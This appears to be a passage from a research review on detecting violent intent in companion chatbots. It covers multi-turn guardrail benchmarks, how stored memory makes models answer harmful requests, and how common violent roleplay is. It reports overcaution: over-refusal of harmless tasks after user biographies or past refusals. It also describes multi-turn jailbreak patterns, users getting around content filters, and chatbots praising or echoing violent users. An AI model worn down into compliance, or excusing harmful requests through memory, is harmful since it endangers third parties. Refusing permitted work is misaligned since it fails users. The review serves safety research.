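CRA-Bench, the test set that accompanies *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, labels the whole session instead of the chatbot's reply. This brings it closer to the problem of violent intent, though most of its attacks are attempts to extract forbidden information. The first version has 1,200 sessions, each with eight user messages. In half of the sessions, risk builds up in one of three ways: the user collects fragments of a forbidden procedure, wears down the chatbot's refusals, or gathers facts about a person.

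The other half are harmless conversations, each matched to an unsafe one in topic and length, so a detector can't do well by reacting to the topic or counting messages. For example, where an unsafe session gathers facts about a fictional private individual, its harmless match asks about a public historical figure such as Marie Curie.

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. An ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of unsafe sessions a detector catches and what share of harmless ones it flags. The area under the curve has a simple interpretation. Pick one unsafe and one harmless session at random, with scores *s*ᵤ and *s*ₕ, and then

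AUROC = P(*s*ᵤ > *s*ₕ) + ½ P(*s*ᵤ = *s*ₕ)

Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give harmless sessions the higher score.

The weighted sum of topic drift, accumulated facts and falling refusals scored 0.598 on average. With its threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe sessions, it also flagged two-thirds of their harmless counterparts. It ranked the fragment sessions and the sessions that wore down refusals almost perfectly, but scored only 0.159 on facts about people. The software looks for names of people and places, and a harmless chat about Marie Curie contains more of them than a chat about an invented victim.

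#### A small network that follows the session

The paper's preferred detector is CRA-Net, a small neural network with about 52,000 adjustable numbers. At each turn it receives a list *x*ₜ of eight measurements, among them the three signals, the length of the reply, the number of newly mentioned people or organisations, and the score from an ordinary per-message filter. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a kind of network that carries a running summary from one step to the next, combines these with its summary of the earlier turns, *h*ₜ₋₁:

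*h*ₜ = GRU(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), *p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned weights, σ is the logistic curve, and *p*ₜ is the resulting risk estimate. To keep CRA-Net from relying on conversation length to estimate risk, its designers trained a second small network to predict the number of turns from the summary, and trained the GRU to make that prediction fail.

On the 240 sessions held back for testing, CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 and wrongly flagged one of the 120 harmless twins. On average its score crossed the threshold a little under two turns before the end of the session. A company could therefore act during the chat, which it can't do with a model that reads only finished transcripts.

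Much of this success came from recognising phrases. A program built the sessions from 75 sentence templates, so the same wording appeared in training and testing. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the templates, CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829, and on fragmented procedures it fell to 0.417, worse than guessing. A variant called CRA-Net DA, trained to disregard the type of attack, scored 0.919 on both versions.

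CRA-Net also needs training examples of the type of attack it has to detect. When trained on two of the three types and tested on the third, it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on fragmented procedures and 0.000 on facts about people. A score of 0.000 means it ranked every harmless session above every unsafe one. When it was trained on four types and tested on a fifth, its average score rose to 0.628. A company would have trouble supplying examples of violent intent because it has very few confirmed cases.

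#### Models that read the whole transcript

Large language models did far better with simpler setups. GPT-4o mini, given the whole transcript and a fixed prompt, scored 1.000 on both versions and flagged no harmless twin. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored 0.996 and 0.992 on an enlarged, paraphrased test with 2,000 sessions and five types of attack. Neither was trained on CRA-Bench, and both were small versions, with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

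These near-perfect scores show that a competent reader can find the evidence in the text. The test was too small to show that wrong flags are rare enough for a large service. With no errors on 120 harmless sessions, the true rate of wrong flags could still plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which is far too high at that scale.

CRA-Bench attacks are also fairly explicit when read from beginning to end. In the worked example of a fragmented procedure, the user's last message asks the chatbot to combine the pieces. Owen never asks for this, because he can combine them himself.

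The paper rules out GPT-4o mini for routine use because of cost, delay and the need to send transcripts to another company. It puts the cost at about $0.0003 per session, or around $3,000 for ten million sessions. That seems affordable for a large service, although companion chats run much longer than eight turns. But rereading the chat from the beginning at every turn takes much more computing time as the chat grows. Computing CRA-Net's own three signals this way took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn session.

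### A test that turn-counting can pass

Same-length twins matter because, without them, a detector can score well on length alone. CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 chats that the paper also examined, has 750 conversations in which an attack builds up gradually and 1,050 in which it doesn't. All the gradual attacks have three user turns, and all the other conversations have one. A program that ignores the text and counts user turns therefore gets an AUROC of 1.

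The weighted sum's AUROC on CoSafe was 0.9999, but a flaw involving the turns made that score misleading. To remove the flaw, the researchers compared the 750 gradual attacks with 132 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. The AUROC fell to 0.083 because the weighted sum's drift signal responds to changes of topic.

CoSafe's other conversations are a poor stand-in for harmless chat because many of them are blunt one-message attacks. In an early check, a threshold set on CoSafe to catch 90% of gradual attacks also flagged all 120 ordinary chats.

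A test of companion moderation could easily have the same flaw. Suppose a company compared the full histories of users whom the police later arrested with those of a random sample of its other users. If the arrested users had talked to their companions for months and most of the others had left after a week, a detector could score very well by measuring how long people stay, and it would then flag the users who stay longest.

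### Attacks from outside the templates

For a harder test, the researchers used the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe, which they say were written by human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). In these attacks, a later message refers back to an earlier one, so the last message may look innocent on its own. The harmless examples were 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats. CRA-Net had been trained only on synthetic sessions.

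The table compares AUROC on the two kinds of data. The synthetic figures for the guard models come from the test with five types of attack, and those for the other detectors come from the test with three.

| Detector | Synthetic, paraphrased | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 | 0.695 |
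| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 | 0.997 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard performed almost equally on synthetic sessions but very differently on human-written ones. A company choosing between them from synthetic tests alone would have missed this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks and the harmless chats come from different collections, so a detector could earn part of its score by recognizing differences in style between them.

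Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 also conflicts with another figure in the same set of results, a false-positive rate of 100% when it catches 90% of the attacks. A detector that has to flag every harmless chat to catch that many attacks can't have an AUROC above 0.95, so the two figures can't both be right for the same scores. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the evidence that Qwen3Guard can tell attacks from harmless chats is better than the evidence that it has a usable threshold.

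CRA-Net DA caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 15.3% of the harmless chats, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 5.9 (0.90 / 0.153). If the same rates held for violent intent, a flag would raise the chance that a user is dangerous from the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 6 in 100,000.

Even this result depends on having the human-written attacks available when setting the threshold. When the researchers kept the threshold that had caught 90% of synthetic attacks, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written ones and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. AUROC doesn't reflect this kind of failure because it measures only how the scores are ordered. A moderation team has to choose a threshold, and one that worked in the laboratory may be badly wrong for a live service.

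The paper's remedy is to set the threshold using ordinary traffic. At a threshold of 0.492, chosen so that CRA-Net DA flagged at most 1% of 1,000 ShareGPT chats, the detector still caught every unsafe session in the synthetic test. But the margin was narrow, because at 0.476, the threshold derived from synthetic sessions alone, it flagged all 1,000 chats.

### Simulated users who talk about violence

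CRA-Bench includes no companions, and CompanionEval tests models outside the apps people use. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a companion app directly in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They opened paid Replika accounts for nine simulated users. Eight represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist helped select the user descriptions.

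Each simulated user began with 40 exchanges of getting-to-know-you conversation, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently from established ones. The scenarios that followed, 25 in all, ran for up to 15 turns each. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate was 31.2% in the scenario where the incel describes a violent fantasy, but that scenario had one user and about 15 exchanges, so the rate reflects only about five harmful replies. On Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

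Juneja and Lomidze labelled the user's messages as well, which the other companion studies did not do. Their categories include hostile aggression, harmful beliefs and "risk intent". GPT-5 did the labelling and matched the human labels on 72 of 100 exchanges, with partly correct answers counted as wrong. These labels are about as close as the simulations come to grading intent. But "risk intent" also covers plans to starve or injure oneself, and the labels apply to one message at a time. Every simulated user belonged to a high-risk group, so the study can't show how often harmless users would receive these labels.

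Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies and refused or set a boundary in only 1.4%, so a detector that looks for falling refusals would have almost nothing to measure. When a companion repeats nearly everything back with approval, its replies contain traces of what the user wrote, so a guard that checks only the replies also partly grades the user. It may flag a hostile user this way, but it would also flag a novelist whose companion plays along with the fiction.

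#### A judge without the history

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious harm, three of them involving homicide. They turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. Four models produced 157,054 replies, about 18 per conversation. In the homicide scenarios, the user moves through five stages, from witnessing and learning violence to systematic cruelty.

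GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. It received the user's message, the reply and a description of the scenario, but not the earlier conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the history because they wanted to know whether each reply suited the message it answered, and a judge that had already read several bad replies might rate the next one lower.

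That is a reasonable way to grade replies, but it prevents the study from measuring what history adds to detection. Unlike any moderator, the judge was also told before it read the chat that the user was heading for violence, because the scenario description included the expected outcome.

Among replies that made a difference, 54.7% in homicide scenarios made matters worse, compared with 23.3% in depression scenarios. In one scenario, a user wrote about keeping something heavy near the door during talks with their parents, "not waving it around, just there", and mentioned that their mother had started crying. Llama 4 Maverick praised the user for asserting boundaries. The user's message is one of the more frightening in the study, but a per-message filter might well pass it because it contains no threat or violent act.

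The models differed even more at the most extreme stage. GPT-5 improved the situation in 92.1% of its replies, while Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model popular for companionship and roleplay, worsened it in 86.5%. All four models ran without the instructions that a company would normally add, so a finished product could behave better or worse. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so the models' replies could neither calm the simulated user nor speed up the escalation.

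#### Tests of single replies and of help with attacks

Park and colleagues designed GAUGE to detect hidden escalation by tracking emotional words as a model writes. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.67 on single exchanges, against 0.59 for a larger version of Llama Guard 3. That is an improvement on a difficult task, but still much closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1.0).

Other tests measure whether a chatbot will help someone who openly plans an attack. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys on ten services, including Character.AI and Replika, and eight of the chatbots were willing to help. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, announces a benchmark for conversations about violent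 extremism. The benchmark comes from Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. Both projects examine how the chatbot responds, so a company could pass such tests with a chatbot that refuses every request for help and still have no way of noticing which users keep asking.

### Wrong flags on dark fiction

None of the detector papers gives a false-positive rate for dark fiction. Liao and colleagues report a rate of 27.05% for safe examples of all kinds. Under their definitions, flagging a violent scene that a companion narrates can count as a correct detection, so a separate rate for violent stories would be hard to interpret. Juneja and Lomidze, like Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, built their scenarios around users at risk and included no comparison group of people writing thrillers for fun. Park and colleagues give no false-positive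 rate at all.

The low rates of wrong flags on ordinary chat don't show how detectors would handle crime fiction. Before using the 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, the researchers removed those with unsafe keywords. This was a sensible way to keep real attacks out of the harmless group, but it probably also removed most of the murder mysteries. A threshold that wrongly flags almost none of the remaining conversations could wrongly flag a great many on a service where a large share of the characters are gangsters.

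The persona-priming sessions in the enlarged CRA-Bench are the closest thing to a fiction control. Their harmless counterparts set up a character for the chatbot in the same way, but then make creative requests instead of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both ranked these sessions perfectly, while CRA-Net scored 0.864 and the weighted sum 0.268.

A guard model that reads the whole transcript doesn't necessarily flag roleplay as unsafe, which is encouraging for a companion service. But in these sessions the unsafe user eventually makes a request that the harmless user doesn't, and the guard only has to detect that request. If Owen and a harmless novelist wrote identical stories, a detector that reads only the story chat would give both the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs would be exactly 0.5, however good the model.

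## How stored memory changes the judgement of a request

A chatbot or reviewer would need evidence from outside Owen's thriller to distinguish him from a harmless novelist. Persistent memory carries some of that evidence from one chat to another, which could help them recognise a dangerous request. But memory can also lose the evidence between chats, or make a dangerous request look reasonable.

### From a remark to a line in the prompt

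Suppose Owen tells Vera, outside the thriller, that he sat in his car by the side door on Thursday until Colin came out, and drove home only because a guard saw him. A reviewer would very much want to know this. Whether it affects a chat two months later depends on the memory software. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides such software into three operations: summarising a conversation, updating the store of notes, and retrieving notes when a new message arrives. The chatbot then has to use the notes correctly.

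The system may never store the remark. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory systems on long dialogues with 20 simulated users. The systems kept between 15% and 74% of the facts they should have. When the researchers padded the dialogues with irrelevant material, one widely used system, Mem0, kept only 3%. The best performer, MemOS, comes from a company that employs several of the researchers. The facts concerned careers, health, relationships and tastes, so the test doesn't show how often a system would fail to store a confession like Owen's.

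A company may also leave the remark out of memory on purpose. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that memory software should withhold potentially sensitive disclosures unless there is a clear reason to keep them. Owen's anger at a colleague would presumably count as sensitive, so a design that protects his privacy could mean that Vera has no note of it.

If the software keeps the remark, it may still soften it. Garg and colleagues give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" shrinking to "allergic to peanuts". Owen's night in the car park could similarly become "Owen sometimes sees Colin after work". Garg and colleagues also tested whether memory systems preserve conditions, such as a character drawing maps only after a negotiation. When they spread the condition over several sentences, all four systems lost or altered important details, and using a stronger language model inside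 the memory system generally didn't help. Losing a condition can make a threat look more or less serious than it was. "I'd go for him if he ever touched my daughter" could become a note that Owen wants to attack Colin, or a note that he is a protective father.

Stored notes also tend to remain after the facts change. The systems in HaluMem missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made, so a note about Owen's anger could easily remain after he and Colin had made peace. They also stored between 19% and 55% of the false details that the chatbot had mentioned and the user had never confirmed. This is a serious problem for companion fiction, because a system could record that Owen went on a stake-out that Vera had only proposed.

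Retrieval software usually looks for the few notes closest in meaning to the new message, so a question about Thursday's overtime might not bring up a note about a parked car. Garg and colleagues found that storing every chat word for word removed the summarising errors but made it harder to find all the relevant facts.

According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants increasingly insert the retrieved notes into the model's input as plain text, within the standing instructions that come before a conversation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that this text is often a flat list, with every note available whether or not it is relevant. In such a list, "waited by the side door on Thursday" could describe Owen or his hero. *ZifaMem* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI companions, found that summarising can turn roleplay into apparent fact. If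 a note doesn't record where it came from, a real act could just as easily end up looking like part of the story.

### PS-Bench and intent legitimation

Even accurate memories can make a chatbot less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which harmless personal facts lead a model to infer a harmless purpose behind a harmful request and answer it when it would otherwise have refused. In one of their examples, stored memory records that a user called Audrey likes hiking, so the chatbot interprets her harmful request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

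Stored memory can change how a chatbot judges a request even when nobody has planted false memories or tricked the chatbot. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user deliberately words a request to get around the model's rules.

To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues built a test called PS-Bench and presented it at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They took ten simulated users with long, harmless chat histories and had each memory system generate notes from them. They then sent 750 harmful requests from eight categories: hate speech, self-harm, medical and financial wrongdoing, abuse, unethical behavior, sexual content and privacy. The chatbot received three retrieved notes with each request. A version without memory received the same requests and prompt template, but no information about the user.

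An automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful. It agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 replies. The main measure is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply. It is called the attack success rate, although no attacker is involved here.

Guo and colleagues paired each of five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) with each of five language models, and the attack success rate rose in all 25 combinations. The table shows each model's rate without memory and with the memory systems that raised it least and most.

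| Model | No memory | Smallest rise | Largest rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 24.51% (A-Mem) | 29.33% (MemU) | 69.0% to 102.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.13% | 26.79% (Mem0) | 29.66% (A-Mem) | 15.8% to 28.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 19.89% (Mem0) | 24.91% (MemU) | 69.3% to 112.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 13.95% (Mem0) | 22.23% (A-Mem) | 61.6% to 157.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 21.41% (Mem0) | 30.93% (LDAgent) | 137.9% to 243.7% |

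The reported rises of between 15.8% and 243.7% are relative to each model's rate of answering harmful requests without memory. In percentage points, the rises run from 3.7 to 21.9. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered harmful requests at similar rates with memory, but the relative figures make GPT-4o mini look much safer because it already answered far more of these requests without memory.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Some requests are also fairly mild. One asks for the best way to get someone fired, and knowing more about the user could reasonably change the right answer.

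None of PS-Bench's eight categories covers planning an attack on a particular person. The nearest is probably abuse, which draws on requests about cruelty to animals and children. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate in that category rose from 7.0% to 37.6% with LDAgent, but GPT-4o mini's rate fell slightly with four of the five memory systems. PS-Bench is therefore good evidence that harmless memories can weaken refusals in general, but only indirect evidence about violence.

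### Which memories make the excuse

Guo and colleagues next added harmless conversations on a single theme (irritability, depression, disease, lack of money or loneliness) to some users' histories. Harmful replies increased mainly in the categories related to the added theme, but the average rate barely changed. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, it rose from 28.55% to 29.19%. The themes seem to have changed which harmful requests the model complied with more than they increased the total. Irritability is the theme closest to user anger.

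Fitting the request to the user's life made the problem worse. A language model wrote 1,986 harmful requests based on the simulated users' plans and possessions. Without memory, Qwen3-235B had an average attack success rate of 11.35% on these requests, about the same as on the ordinary ones. With MemOS, the rate was 29.26%. Deborah, a simulated user who had lost people close to her and relied heavily on the chatbot, had one of the highest rates. This is worrying for companion services because they encourage that kind of reliance.

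Harmful replies also became more common with more memory. For GPT-4o mini with LDAgent, the rate of harmful replies rose from 25.05% with one retrieved note to 31.18% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the usual three notes raised the rate from 28.05% to 33.64%.

The notes sometimes have little to do with the request. In one case, a user asks how to rewire a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. The retrieved notes are about hiking, cycling and camping, yet the chatbot calls it an intense project and starts giving advice. Perhaps the notes just make the user seem like a nice person with hobbies.

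Guo and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests with those of clearly malicious and clearly harmless ones. They found that adding memories moved the representations of harmful requests closer to those of the clearly harmless ones. This fits their explanation, but adding any harmless text to a prompt might produce some of the same shift.

Mem0, which tends to store short, abstract notes, caused the smallest rise with four of the five models. Vague notes contain fewer details that a model could use to excuse a request. They would also be less likely to record what Owen did in the car park, so the safest memory system for the chatbot may not be the most useful one for a reviewer.

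### A reminder that restores refusals

Guo and colleagues tried a remedy in which a language model first picks out any retrieved notes that might make the request seem legitimate. The model then writes the chatbot a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften its response to a dangerous request. The notes stay in the prompt.

They tested this on GPT-4o mini with three memory systems. The attack success rate fell from 28.73% to 19.63% with MemOS, from 28.46% to 19.40% with MemU, and from 29.66% to 24.14% with A-Mem. The relative reduction averaged about 27%.

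Two of these rates are below the 23.13% that the model scored with no memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of memory. It probably makes the chatbot more cautious in general, since its instructions call for refusal when a request even hints at violent urges or psychological distress. On a service that permits dark fiction, such a reminder could block many ordinary stories.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the chatbots could still answer questions about the user's past, but didn't measure whether they began refusing harmless requests. MemOS and MemU answered those questions about as well as before, while A-Mem did clearly worse. The paper gives two different scores for A-Mem after the change, 24.38 and 21.16, down from 29.95. The higher figure matches a number from a neighbouring column, so it may be a copying error.

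### Memory that raises suspicion

Memory can also make a chatbot more cautious. If stored memories show that a user is furious with someone, the chatbot could refuse a question it would answer for a stranger. Ideally, it would refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones. *PReMind* (2026) tests both abilities for physical hazards, scoring whether a model detects a risk that only a personal memory reveals and whether it avoids unwarranted warnings. Models built only for safety overlooked personal facts, while models built only for personalisation missed visible hazards.

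The closest experiment on users' states of mind is *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim gave AI agents 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts under three conditions: no information about the user, a short biography mentioning a job and hobbies, and the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

Refusals of harmful tasks mostly increased, but so did refusals of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography, and 46.0% when a sentence about mental health was added. More than half of that increase came from the job and hobbies in the biography, which is hard to explain as a response to a sign of danger. The mental-health sentence usually had a modest additional effect, which was not always statistically reliable.

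DeepSeek 3.2 was tested in both experiments, with opposite results. In PS-Bench, personal information made it answer more harmful requests. In Yildirim's test, its average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the biography and 29.2% with the disclosure. The choice of model can't explain the difference. PS-Bench told the chatbot to reply in a natural, spoken tone and to use memories where appropriate, while Yildirim put a few lines about the user before a task for an agent that uses software tools. How a company presents personal information to the model may matter as much as the information itself.

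Emotion in the message itself causes a similar problem. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person emotional statement in front of otherwise identical requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.19% to 21.35%, while harmful requests showed no consistent shift towards refusal. If emotion stored in memory has the same effect, the model would refuse more harmless requests from upset users without reliably stopping more harmful ones.

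Past refusals can also make a model more likely to refuse ordinary requests. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in agents' history before giving them ordinary tasks. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none, but one of the larger Qwen models refused only 0.8%. A companion that had refused several violent scenes might therefore start refusing unrelated requests.

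None of these experiments stored a user's anger or violent writing in a memory system and then measured refusals. Yildirim's came closest, with one sentence about mental health in the prompt. Remembered anger also may not make a chatbot more careful, because memory can make a model more agreeable. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that failures involving sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. A companion that remembers how badly Colin behaved may therefore take Owen's side.

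### One question, three memories

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a companion chatbot, "How could I work out when Dana leaves home and when she gets back?" The chatbot's memory might contain nothing relevant, the note "writes crime novels", or the note "furious at ex-partner".

| Stored note | How a dangerous question could pass | How a harmless question could look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing in the wording is violent, so the chatbot offers suggestions | The chatbot treats any question about someone's movements as stalking |
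| "Writes crime novels" | The chatbot takes Dana for a character, but she is real | A reviewer connects murder plots with a real name, but the user is planning a surprise party |
| "Furious at ex-partner" | The chatbot sympathises and assumes that the user wants to avoid Dana | Dana is the ex-partner, and the user needs to arrange when to collect the children |

Without stored memory, the most sensible response is probably to ask who Dana is. Either note makes that question seem less necessary because it suggests an answer. The novelist's note is true but doesn't establish whether Dana is in the book. The note about the ex-partner has no name or date. Dana might be the ex-partner's new girlfriend, and a reviewer who checked only the ex-partner's name would miss her. The quarrel might also have ended a year ago. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes similar errors in mental-health support, where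 a chatbot keeps applying an early label after the user has changed, or remembers its own past reassurance and plays down worsening symptoms.

Even an accurate note about anger is weak evidence on its own. Suppose the note is 20 times as common among users with violent intent as among others, and that, among users with the note, those with violent intent are five times as likely to ask about someone's schedule. If 1 in 100,000 users has violent intent, the chance for a user who has the note and asks about a schedule would be about 1 in 1,000. That may justify a closer look, but nearly all such users would be harmless. The factor of five might well be too high, because separated parents often ask about each other's schedules.

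Unlike a silent reviewer, the companion can ask the user what they mean. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental-health support, one participant wanted the chatbot to "ask what somebody means" before refusing. A novelist can answer "Is Dana someone in your book?" in a few seconds. Someone who means to hurt Dana can lie, but the lie would give a reviewer a specific claim to compare with earlier chats.

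### What a safety reviewer should read

The companion's own memory is useful to read because it is short, already exists, and helps explain why the chatbot replied as it did. The retrieved notes can also warn of a bad reply in advance. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved notes before the model answers. In two sets of tests, it caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations that memory went on to cause. But the violations were mistakes by AI agents, such as leaking one patient's details to another, and these figures don't show how many harmless requests the monitor also flagged.

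But the companion's memory is poor evidence of a user's intentions. The software writes it to improve conversation, losing information in the ways described above, and users can change it. Some of the people interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) removed conversations to shape what the chatbot "knew" about them. They had ordinary reasons, but Owen could delete any mention of the car park just as easily. An automated reviewer is usually a language model too, so the harmless notes that lead a chatbot to excuse a request might also mislead the reviewer, although PS-Bench didn't test this.

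A separate record seems better for safety review, provided it contains more than another set of summaries. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) recommends that memory systems keep an auditable record of when and why each memory was stored, and which conversation it came from. Each entry should also show whether the user was speaking in character, and link to the original messages so that a person can read them before acting. OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes kept for a limited time, are one existing example.

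Moderation also requires connecting facts scattered across the record. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests memory systems on 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several sessions. It treats combining them as a privacy violation, and checks separately whether the clues reached the model and whether the model connected them. A reviewer trying to link Owen's villain to his colleague needs both steps to work. The same ability would let the company infer many things users never chose to disclose.

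This record should probably stay out of the companion's prompt, since the experiments on disclosure and emotion suggest that it could make the chatbot refuse harmless requests. The reviewer should still be able to see which notes the companion retrieved for a worrying reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran each request with and without memory to find out what memory had changed, and a company could do the same. If an automated reviewer judged the question about Dana harmless only when it saw the note "writes crime novels", a person could check whether the novel has a character named Dana.

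Safety records mostly describe people who did nothing wrong. *What should AI forget?* found that many sensitive disclosures came from a real need for help. Users who learn that a company keeps a record of their angriest moments may stop talking about them. The paper's proposals cover only memory that the user and the chatbot can see, not the company's internal access to data, so they don't settle how long a safety record should be kept. Deleting these records after a set period would limit the harm from a note about a quarrel that ended long ago, but it would also erase evidence of the early stages of a plan that developed slowly.

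## How common violent roleplay is among real companion users

Violent roleplay is common among companion-chatbot users, though estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. Deng and colleagues logged a week of chats by 102 adults on their research platform. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and collected chat histories from 237 of them. Two other studies of Character.AI used public material. Kieserman and colleagues examined character descriptions, and Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed what users write on Reddit.

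| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kieserman and colleagues | Popular characters whose descriptions involve violence or abuse | 22% |
| Kieserman and colleagues | The same, for randomly chosen characters | 12% |
| Deng and colleagues | Message pairs flagged for violence | 9.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat sessions with "risky and dark roleplay" | 30.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Reddit posts expressing interest in violent roleplay | 5.6% |

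The figure for chat sessions is the highest partly because sessions averaged about 100 messages, and a session counted if the theme came up even once. The theme also includes illicit and taboo scenarios of every kind, not only violent ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found people seeking emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions. This share and the share with dark roleplay add up to 111%, so at least 11% of sessions contained both. Some of the requests for support may have been part of a story. Even so, a reviewer should expect ordinary users' chats to contain both grim fiction and real troubles.

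### Violent characters and the people who seek them out

Character.AI displays how many messages users have exchanged with each character. Among violent characters, Kieserman and colleagues recorded 133.8 million messages for "Mafia Boss Fling", 38.2 million for a clingy admirer who "will kill for you", and 23.4 million for a partner who yells at the user and slaps them. The median was 28.8 million among the popular characters and 796 among the random ones, so the 22% figure is probably a better guide than the 12% figure to what most users encounter.

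In these descriptions, the character is usually violent towards the user, who might play a hostage, a debtor or a frightened spouse. A filter that scores each message together with its reply could flag such a chat for weeks even if the user never writes anything violent.

The study defines violence broadly, including yelling, humiliation, and words such as "ruthless" that only imply a readiness to cause harm. It also examined what creators wrote when they set up a character, not the chats that followed, so a character described as a serial killer may spend most of his chats on ordinary topics.

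Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label 22,374 posts from the main Character.AI forum on Reddit, written between October 2022 and March 2025. One of five motive labels, "violence play", covered users who wanted fights that would be unsafe or impossible in real life, or who wanted to dominate a chatbot and feel powerful. It was the least common motive, applying to 1,254 posts, or 15.0% of those that gave any motive for using the service. The most common was the wish for a friend, partner or family, at 35.8%.

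The true share may be lower, because the model found 134 motives in a check on 400 posts, while the researchers found 86. The sample also came from the forum's top-ranked posts, and people who post on Reddit may differ from other users.

Some of this violence is hard to take seriously. In one scene a user posted, a smirking character towers over the user's character, who responds by turning the other's blood into dishwasher liquid. Another user tried to make a character tear off someone's genitals, got no reply, and conceded that this was probably justified. Ma and colleagues describe this as testing the limits of the filter, and report that some users who want violent scenes push back against moderation.

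Testing the filter is weak evidence of violent intent, because people do it for many other reasons. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts about companion chatbots and found users sharing ways to get around Character.AI's filters. Their complaints were mostly about sex and romance. One user reported that the filter had started blocking cuddling and kissing.

Ma and colleagues suggest that creators and users rate characters for intensity, so that people know when they are choosing risky material. Moderators could also use these ratings to estimate how much violence to expect in a chat before reading it.

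### A week of logged chats

Character descriptions and Reddit posts give only indirect evidence of what people do in their chats. Deng and colleagues first interviewed 16 adults in Australia who used companion chatbots, then recruited 102 more for a 14-day study. They excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment.

Participants chose from 500 characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. They had to chat for at least about ten minutes a day for seven days, then stopped for a week. They reported their mood by emoji three times a day during the chatting week, and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. When asked how the characters compared with those they had used before, 93 of the 102 rated the experience at least as good as expected.

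The chats contained 17,305 pairs of a participant's message and the character's reply. The researchers ran every pair through OpenAI's moderation tool, and two of the researchers checked the flagged pairs. Violence was the most common flag (1,658 pairs), followed by harassment (1,153). Hate, self-harm and sexual content were rare.

In one pair flagged for violence, a participant gleefully dismembers an enemy while Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese manga, urges them on. The characters rarely refused such scenes.

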